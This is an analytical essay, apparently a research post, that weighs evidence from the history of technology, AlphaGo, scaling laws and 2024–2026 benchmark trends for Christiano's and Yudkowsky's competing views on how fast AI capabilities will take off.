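Even so, the evidence favours Christiano on the question he and Yudkowsky were discussing. AI companies are using AI throughout their research, and it is probably making them noticeably faster, while Kaplan still writes of self-improvement without human oversight as something to avoid. In 2021 Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if a "weird powerful prototype" had appeared before anyone had used AI to automate large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions weren't useful for it or because big companies hadn't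 adopted them. Both conditions have turned out to be mostly false. However, his view allowed for some use of AI inside laboratories, and a new kind of system could still come from outside the current approach. The evidence also doesn't show how quickly AI will go from helping with half of the tasks to doing the research without people.

### The prediction about automated experiments

On 21 September 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano to name things that should not happen before the world economy had doubled in four years. One of Christiano's answers was "automated researchers who can do ML [machine learning] experiments from 2020 without human input". He had said a few minutes earlier that such things could happen at the beginning of the four-year doubling, so his prediction requires only that the doubling has started when the automated researchers appear.

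Whether these automated researchers have appeared depends on what counts as a researcher. A typical experiment from 2020 might involve training a modest neural network, changing one component and comparing the results. Current agents can write the code for this, start the runs, monitor them and report the results. The tasks in OpenAI's figures come from research on far larger and more complicated systems, so the agents' 46% success rate on them probably understates how well they would do on the simpler work of 2020. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. If a researcher only has to run experiments like those of 2020, automated researchers already exist. On a stricter reading, they would also have to choose their questions, carry a project through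 for months and judge which results matter. OpenAI's figures cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they can't show that AI does this reliably.

The looser reading fits Christiano's words better, since he specified experiments and deliberately chose ones that would soon be old-fashioned. If agents reached that level by October 2026, his prediction can be correct only if the world economy doubles by about October 2030. If output grows by 3.4% in the first of those years, in line with current forecasts, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three. The prediction will therefore very probably fail, though strictly it has not failed yet.

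It looks likely to fail because of the link between research and the economy. Christiano expected any AI that could do this work to transform other industries at about the same time, whereas Yudkowsky expected the economy to adopt little of what AI could offer. AI that can run experiments has arrived gradually, as Christiano expected, while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected.

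## Whether past technologies arrived in jumps

Because nobody could observe a takeoff in advance, Christiano suggested on 21 September 2021 that he and Yudkowsky first compare their views of how older technologies had arrived. He expected AI to be like "early computers, or modern semiconductors, or airplanes", and added rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He said Yudkowsky was forecasting that AI would be like nuclear weapons. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the outer limit of what was plausible, a case where somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage over everyone else. He suspected, largely correctly, that Yudkowsky also thought he was extrapolating from ordinary history. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily have pointed to the Wright Flyer, the powered aeroplane of 1903.

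### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano might be disagreeing about whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a measure of a large industry's overall performance. Christiano agreed, and added that innovations turn into industries as they begin to matter. He argued that a new device usually works badly, so it earns little and few people work on it. As it improves, money comes in, and once many people are looking for improvements, nobody gets far ahead. He based this on the beliefs that valuable technologies generally take a lot of work and that bigger returns attract more people, and was slightly more confident of the first.

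The Flyer fits this account fairly well. It could travel only a few hundred feet, and Christiano said that somebody had to make it much better before it was important, which was closely related to why so few people were working on it. Cotra explained that he didn't count the flight at Kitty Hawk as a jump in the relevant sense. He expected smooth progress on measures that many people were trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. She added that, on his view, AI had already had its Kitty Hawk moment.

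Two of Yudkowsky's other examples also began small. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, initially produced about half a watt. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and the next year somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins did not reach a trillion dollars until 2021. Yudkowsky thought the first AGI might come from a tiny group outside the well-funded centre and have a large effect straight away, but none of the four examples did both. The Flyer and Bitcoin show that such a group can build something nobody else has, but neither had a large effect immediately. The atomic bomb did, but the richest country in the world built it.

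Yudkowsky replied that an aeroplane needs an industry to improve it, whereas he was thinking of a machine that would improve itself and so bypass the economy. He also said that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", and that he would be far less worried if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons. He thought the Wright Flyer simply happened one day, and doubted that anyone at the time could have predicted it by studying the travel industry. He agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people at about fifty members.

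### The AI Impacts study

Christiano said that people had looked at every example they could find, and that almost nothing resembled what Yudkowsky was imagining. The largest such search is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the sources included questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and a search of Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

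They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. Old data are often patchy, so a researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising. If it was, they called the jump robust.

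Researchers at AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
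| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
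| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these achieved little. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

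The transatlantic flight of 1919 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast as the best ships. Aircraft had improved steadily for sixteen years, but the record for crossing speed jumped because their speed didn't count until they had enough range. An AI could likewise get steadily cleverer while remaining too unreliable to work alone, then have a sudden effect when it becomes reliable enough.

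Such jumps can be predictable, though. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to cross was certain to beat the aircraft record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast this. Likewise, people who had followed aviation had no reason to be astonished by the aeroplane's speed in 1919.

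The number of jumps the researchers found also depended on what was measured. They distinguished a product's features, which are desirable but not its main purpose, from measures of how well it does its job. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day measures performance. The 16 trends for product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Christiano's account predicts this difference, since people put most of their effort into what a product is for. But there were only six trends for product performance, and two of them contained a jump.

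### What base rate follows

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound because its researchers had gone looking for jumps. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 3% over thirty years. Yet these few jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. In a comment under his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that big jumps accounted for a similar share of progress in algorithms, about 10% on problems that people care about.

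The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump. If a third of these proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 8%. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement, and a list of famous technologies probably favours dramatic ones. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three, which suggests a higher rate, though eight is a very small sample.

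For AI, Sempere raised the chance of such a jump to 30%, and admitted that he had not done this in a principled way.

None of these rates settles the dispute, partly because the method leaves out first appearances. The researchers measured each jump against an earlier trend, so the Flyer could not count as a jump in powered flight, because there had been none before it. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. AI Impacts' claim that large jumps are rare also excludes first appearances. The base rate applies to AGI if it is the latest in a long line of similar systems, but the study is of little use if AGI is the first of its kind, as Yudkowsky thought.

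Years are also an awkward unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter under Sempere's post imagined a secret $1 trillion project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The project would be ten thousand times as big, yet it would count as a jump of slightly under four years at the rate AI computing power had been growing. Similarly, an AI that made Davidson's entire median takeoff in one leap would be less than three years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it as a jump. The rarity of century-long jumps is therefore not much reassurance about AI.

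Christiano's warning period also depends on growth rates staying fairly steady. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. She offered this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

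### The atomic bomb

How sudden the atomic bomb looks depends on the measure. By power per weight, it was extremely sudden. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice, which is two doublings. The first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of eleven more doublings that would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about 7,000 years, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. The jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the chain reaction, which Yudkowsky uses as an analogy for self-improvement, is a different discontinuity, in which a single pile goes from inert to extremely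 reactive.

Destruction per dollar may not have jumped in 1945. AI Impacts estimated the cost per ton of explosive power, in roughly 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| An additional early atomic bomb | $16,800 |
| The first nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

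These estimates are rough. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the casing and fuse, so they make conventional bombs look too cheap. A single large explosion also wastes much of its energy, because the area that a blast destroys grows roughly with its energy to the power two-thirds. One explosion of 20,000 tons therefore destroys only about 740 times the area that a one-ton explosion does. On the other hand, a single aircraft could deliver the atomic bomb.

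Christiano thought it no coincidence that the United States built the atomic bomb first. He estimated that the country accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and that the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, took a couple of percent of the total. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* puts the project at about 1% of America's 1943 output, spread over a few years. Physicists mostly came to think such a weapon plausible only from about 1939, and AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that nobody had considered the investment earlier and turned it down. So the money arrived very soon after the idea became credible, as Christiano would expect. But the bomb did not follow a series of weaker, still useful atomic weapons, which his view would need for there to be years of visible effects.

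AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, though he had not checked his patterns rigorously. The clearest exception he knows of is the atomic bomb. He thinks this is because its makers worked in a hurry, in secret and with extremely scarce materials, so they could not spend time and materials on a useless version first. A commenter objected that physics was enough to explain the exception, since even the crude Hiroshima bomb was far more powerful than any conventional one. Korzekwa replied that the laser had at least as great an advantage over other lights, but the first laser was still not very useful, because trying out designs was cheap. If he is right about the bomb, AI should be more like the laser, since developers can train many small models before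 they pay for a large one.

Yudkowsky had expected someone to argue that the atomic bomb was not a jump. He asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss it too, on the grounds that it arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war and that the United States had bluffed Japan into thinking it could drop one every week. He said there was surely some graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual.

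The cost table is such a graph, but only for the first few years. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT. It was the usual terrible first version, weighing more than 70 tons, and no bomber could carry it. Two years later there were designs that aircraft could carry. At $10,500 a ton, the same amount of TNT would have cost about $105 billion, several times as much as the whole Manhattan Project, so hydrogen bombs must have been far cheaper per ton. By 1960, according to Grace, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT for its weight, another thousandfold gain since 1945, or a doubling about every year and a half.

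Christiano had said roughly this about costs. He thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars made nuclear weapons a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, "but not totally insane". The planned American weapons cost about 1/26 as much per ton as TNT did. By this measure, the bomb took several years after its first appearance to reach its full effect. But that describes the bomb from the perspective of the country that owned it. A commenter under Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs, and one could ask the same about the bomb from the perspective of Hiroshima.

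### Whether bridges are evidence about algorithms

Bensinger doubted that this history should count for much. He compared a universe that contains his hypothetical algorithm for human-level science with one that doesn't, and said there is no reason for ships or bridges to grow more abruptly in one than in the other. Their history therefore can't help us work out which universe we live in.

Shulman thought the history of technology could inform forecasts about AI. That history covers a vast range of ideas, including those of computer science, and suggests that progress isn't concentrated in a few enormous discoveries. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly as AI began to improve its own hardware and software, but he called a huge leap in algorithms at the same moment a "separate, additional miracle".

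Over the following days Bensinger offered another example, in which an alien tells somebody in 1800 that new physics will one day produce bombs that can destroy a city. He argued that this person should estimate how much more such a bomb might destroy by thinking about the physics, and would learn almost nothing from the first telescope or steam engine. Shah replied that one still needs a starting estimate. If 1 technology in 20 had made a sudden leap in its effects, he would start with a probability of about 5% and adjust it as he learned more. He considered "entirely new physics" a good reason to adjust it a lot, but he saw nothing comparable in AI, and asked why AGI wouldn't just be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

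Bensinger answered that he was reasoning from a familiar example, humans, who can do particle physics although nothing in their evolution required it. He said general intelligence had already taken over the world once. He compared continuing to ask how often technologies in general do that to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

To reach even odds of a sudden leap, someone who starts at Shah's 5% needs evidence 19 times as likely in a world with a leap as in one without it, while someone who starts at Sempere's 24% needs evidence only about three times as likely. The choice between these starting points matters little if an argument about how minds work is very strong or very weak. Shah was right to want some starting point, but it matters less the more specific knowledge of AI one has. Bensinger was puzzled that anybody could call Yudkowsky's sort of world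 "bonkers" on the strength of economic history, but said he would not have been puzzled by somebody who gave it 25%. Christiano, who had used the word, later gave that sort of world 10 to 20%.

Christiano described his method as "the simplest thing in the world". He expected progress in each field to resemble its past progress. He thought Yudkowsky must be doing much the same, because otherwise Yudkowsky would be surprised every year by how boringly batteries and solar panels improved. Christiano concluded that their disagreement must come from Yudkowsky's belief that AGI is unlike earlier AI.

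On 28 September, Yudkowsky tried to show that gradualist reasoning fails elsewhere too. He said that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite having almost unlimited money to offer and billions of people to choose from. Yudkowsky argued that if there are such large gaps in ability between people, whose brains are so similar, the gaps between AI projects should be even larger. Christiano saw no conflict between people differing greatly and technologies improving gradually. The example was also poorly supported, because when Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky gave only his memory of what an acquaintance had just told him.

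### Where a field ends

It is hard to say whether the Wright brothers worked in a crowded field, and the same problem arises for AI. A commenter on the first conversation pointed out that if a small group reached AGI by an unfamiliar method, a supporter of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was a crowded field but that few people had been working on that method.

Another commenter suggested that narrow fields should be jumpier simply because broad ones average over many parts. This is true, but how much averaging smooths progress depends on the kind of average used. Suppose a field has 100 equally important parts, and one improves a thousandfold while the rest don't change. The field has improved by about 7% if one averages the number of doublings, but about elevenfold if one adds up the output of all the parts. The person who had raised the objection replied that the effects of inventions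 are very unequal, so the right average probably leaves a fair amount of jumpiness.

She also questioned which way the causation runs. A field attracts a crowd when it offers many small, profitable improvements, but not when progress requires a few large ideas. The crowd working on AI would then be evidence that small improvements are available now, but not strong evidence that no large one remains.

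Christiano's best answer defined the field by the task instead of the method. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. New methods usually start out worse than the old ones, he said, and where the stakes are high, people notice and invest well before the new method pulls ahead, so someone tracking both methods can see the change coming. The claim is testable, since a sudden overtaking would count against it. There may still be little warning if the new method improves very fast or its developers keep it to themselves. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely within five. Nearly five years later, the leading systems are still large neural networks of the same broad family as GPT-3.

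## Choosing what to measure, and smooth curves drawn afterwards

Choosing a measure leaves as much room for hindsight as choosing a field. Someone who already knows how a technology developed can usually find one quantity that rose smoothly and another that jumped. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence for Christiano's view only if people chose the measure before they knew the outcome.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. Each time a chess program's computer doubles in speed, the program examines twice as many positions, but it searches only about 0.4 of a level deeper into the game, and its rating rises by perhaps 60 points at most. If computers keep doubling in speed at regular intervals, the number of positions grows exponentially, while search depth and rating rise at a steady or even slowing rate. Grace concluded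 that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

Averaging can also hide jumps. Programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, but progress on individual problems was uneven. One problem took half an hour in 1994 and about a tenth of a second in 1996. Another still took more than 50 minutes in 1998, but only three seconds in 2001. Surveys that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did, so hindsight made progress look faster here rather than smoother.

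### Computer Go in stones and in Elo points

On 20 September 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. Their argument about it, recorded in Christiano and colleagues, is the most detailed example of how the choice of measure can affect how big a jump seems.

Elo ratings express differences in strength as chances of winning. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, which is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. The same progress can look quite different on another scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, revisits an earlier argument that used the straight line of chess ratings to show that exponentially better inputs can produce slower improvement in performance. Some readers had replied that a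 straight line in Elo was an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions are correct, since chess programs gained about 50 points a year, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.33 each year.

Go players also measure strength in stones, because a weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game starts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates one amateur rank, or roughly one stone, with a gap of 230 Elo points.

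Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Christiano said that by 2012 they had reached the fourth or fifth amateur dan, the level of a strong club player. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, was four to five stones stronger and, by his count, came four years later, so it was roughly on trend. DeepMind's tests support this, since AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, after giving it four free moves.

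DeepMind's programs then gained about eight more stones. Christiano first estimated that the result was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and attributed about three of those to extra computing power. That suggested a lead of about six years, and he said he would still accept a lead of five after allowing for how DeepMind had estimated the ratings.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone would count in stones when Elo was the obvious measure, and what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. He worried that somebody had searched afterwards for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that by a stone he only meant a fixed number of Elo points, but he also redid the calculation in Elo. The final system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, and the earlier rate of progress was about 200 points a year, so 16 years of progress had happened in 5, which put it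 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because ratings from games between related programs exaggerate differences at the top. This suggested seven to nine years, though his overall best guess was ten.

The choice between stones and Elo points explains only a small part of the change from five years to ten. At 230 Elo points to the stone, 3,200 points are 14 stones. At one stone a year, that puts the system nine years ahead, compared with eleven when measured in Elo. The rest of the change comes from Christiano's first estimate of the system's strength, which was too low, and from how much he subtracted for hardware and self-play. He called the system AlphaZero, but his figures are for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) give approximate ratings for the whole series in *AlphaGo Zero*.

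| Program | Elo rating | Gain over the one before | Years of progress at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | – | – |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,100 | 1,200 | 6 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,700 | 600 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Over 5,000 | Over 200 | Over 1 |

Go programs departed from their earlier trend mostly after the first AlphaGo. In the two years between the match with Fan Hui in October 2015 and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's programs improved more than Go programs would have in nine years at the old rate.

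Christiano's best defence was that the Go trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Grace had finished the report in December 2013, which slightly strengthens his case. By Christiano's figures, the best humans were five to seven stones stronger than the programs of 2012, so extending the trend would have predicted a machine champion between 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The forecast was a little late, but much closer than the common view, reported in the AlphaGo paper, that a win over any professional was at least a decade away. Shulman said this analysis was a big part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee.

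The trend thus predicted the date of the victory fairly well, but not that programs would soon afterwards be about ten years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts recorded a jump only if it exceeded ten years, so whether Go contains one depends on how much one subtracts for hardware and self-play. Progress does not look sudden if one instead measures how long programs took to cross the range of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that they took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the best player.

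### Clock speeds and Moravec's forecast

A measure that people chose in advance can also stop tracking what they cared about. Yudkowsky recalled in Shulman and Yudkowsky that in 2000 everybody was impressed by rising processor clock speeds and by home computers that got noticeably faster every year. That version of Moore's law stopped. He said people can still draw a graph on which Moore's law continues, but home computers got a lot faster between 1990 and 2000 and did not between 2010 and 2020.

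For AI, though, the redrawn graph was more useful. Neural networks split their work among thousands of small processors, so they depend more on the number of operations per dollar than on the speed of any one processor. Someone in 2000 who knew this could have chosen the right version of Moore's law, but they could not have identified it from the graphs alone.

Yudkowsky made a related point about forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue he published in December 2021. One of its characters is the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky wrote that they did so in 2008 and considered this an excellent forecast, though Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed that speed in 2002. In the dialogue,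 Moravec concludes that strong AI should also arrive around 2010, which it didn't. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how well people understand minds, and how much computing power AI requires at a given level of understanding, but Moravec had a graph only for the first of these.

Moravec's forecast is a weaker example than Yudkowsky made it seem, because the 2010 date was for a supercomputer costing $10 million. Moravec expected the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028. That forecast doesn't look foolish now. Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because nobody could tell from a smooth hardware curve how much hardware would be enough for human equivalence.

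### EfficientZero

When Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero in November 2021, he was himself choosing an example after seeing the result. The program needed only 100,000 frames of each Atari game, about two hours of play. He thought the result would falsify Christiano's view because it came from what he considered the most AGI-like part of AI at the time, where DeepMind had already put substantial effort into a program called MuZero.

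In Christiano and Yudkowsky's discussion, Shah noted that EfficientZero scored about 2.7 times as well as the previous best program, which he considered a big deal but not crazy. Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores was meaningless. He wanted to know how many frames the earlier program would have needed to do equally well, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. The independent researcher Gwern guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero.

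Christiano compared EfficientZero's gain with earlier progress. He guessed that the number of frames needed had fallen fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, before EfficientZero cut it fourfold again. On those guesses, the two earlier years averaged a 2.8-fold gain a year, so EfficientZero made about sixteen months of progress in twelve. If the true gain was tenfold, it made a little over two years of progress. Christiano suspected the gain was more than fourfold, which would make the result at least possibly surprising.

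Christiano then found that MuZero had not held the record. The best earlier program came from a much smaller academic group, and EfficientZero combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching for moves. He thought that joining the two would have been enough to break the record by a good margin, which suggested that nobody had been trying very hard to beat it. He would have been much more surprised by EfficientZero's result if DeepMind had recently made a serious attempt at the record and failed.

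Yudkowsky thought the AI that ended the world might come from a similarly neglected area of research. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening, and said that more work would go into anything close to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021. Yudkowsky also argued, correctly, that if EfficientZero didn't count because Atari was unprofitable, neither should most of the smooth graphs he himself had offered in October as evidence for Christiano's view. Christiano could only reply that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and offer to make predictions in advance.

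But one surprising result could not falsify a view of this kind. Christiano said that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given, say, a 10% chance. If researchers follow 30 benchmarks and each has a 10% chance of a big jump in a given year, about three should jump. Picking one of those afterwards as evidence is the same mistake as picking a smooth graph afterwards.

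### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws seemed to offer a measure that people had chosen in advance. Researchers fit a curve to the loss of small models, meaning their error in predicting text, and extend it to predict the loss of larger ones. In the 2020 paper that Shulman cited, loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing power reduced loss by about 11%.

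Such a curve doesn't show which abilities a model will have. In September 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that GPT-4 might have about 30 times as much effective computing power as GPT-3. By the formula, its loss would be about 16% lower, but nobody could work out from this whether it would pass a law exam. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4's benchmark results followed the graph and it still did not seem much smarter in conversation. He thought the meaning of the graphs breaks down before the graphs themselves eventually do. Shulman answered that people's impressions of how much sense a model made had tracked the benchmarks well, and he expected this to continue.

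They also disagreed about which input to use. Cotra asked whether anybody would train a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Yudkowsky said that of course somebody would, if only for the headline, perhaps with a design that uses only a small part of the network at a time. He worried that if such a model disappointed, people would switch to counting training operations, and then adjust that figure too until the theory fitted. Shulman replied that the scaling experiments had kept the design fixed, so their results had never applied to other kinds of model. Cotra added that the scaling-law researchers had done their work before GPT-3 and had correctly predicted its performance. This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, because nobody could have chosen the curve to fit GPT-3.

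Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, but warned that betting on trends resembles picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. Suppose, for illustration, that one theory gives a trend a 95% chance of continuing each year and a rival theory gives it 80%. Each year the trend continues favours the first theory by a factor of 1.19, but a break favours the rival by a factor of 4, which cancels the evidence from about eight years of continuation.

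GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and lower loss still came with an improvement over GPT-3 that users easily noticed. Yudkowsky had considered a breakdown in this pattern more likely by GPT-6 than by GPT-4, and Shulman was confident about only the next couple of factors of ten, so this success should not make either of them much more confident about models well beyond GPT-4.

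Researchers also disputed which abilities appear, and when. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and sufficiently large ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers had scored the tasks.

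Suppose a model must get all ten symbols of an answer right. If it gets each symbol right half the time, it gives a perfect answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per symbol, this rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. The model's accuracy on each symbol can therefore rise smoothly while its score seems to jump from near zero. Many of the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose these gentler scores after the jumps had appeared, so Yudkowsky's suspicion of hindsight applies to them too. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is usually useless, so the harsher score is often closer to what people need. The gentler score is still useful for forecasting, because someone who had tracked the chance of getting each symbol right could have predicted the jump in perfect answers.

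### Capability trends from 2024 to 2026

METR publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is easier to interpret than loss. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon grew from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to the educational group Globaia. That is roughly fifteen doublings, or about one every six months.

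The trend fits both men's expectations, since it looks steady on an axis where each step is a doubling and explosive on an ordinary one. The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks and starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which left the long-run rate almost unchanged but made recent progress look much faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses an even later starting year and finds the fastest growth.

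| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | Old or new | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | Old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | New | About 110 days | About tenfold |

Forecasters can at least use this measure in advance. Cotra did so in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and she raised her median guess to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Then, early in the year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The trend had been roughly right, but she concluded that her forecast had been too cautious.

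The measure became less reliable just as it was becoming most relevant. METR had few tasks left that the latest models could not do, and it considers figures above 16 hours less trustworthy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. As of October 2026, several of the newest leading models had no published horizon. So nobody can use METR's curve to check whether progress was still smooth in late 2026.

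Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which also describes estimates from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

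Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models. In its analysis, the leading scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But the timing doesn't quite fit, because Epoch AI's index began rising faster five months before they appeared. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the bend in METR's data in February or March 2024 and finds several non-reasoning models on the faster line. Reasoning models probably account for much of the continued speed, but they can't have started an acceleration that began before they existed. With so few models to fit, the date of the bend could be wrong by several months.

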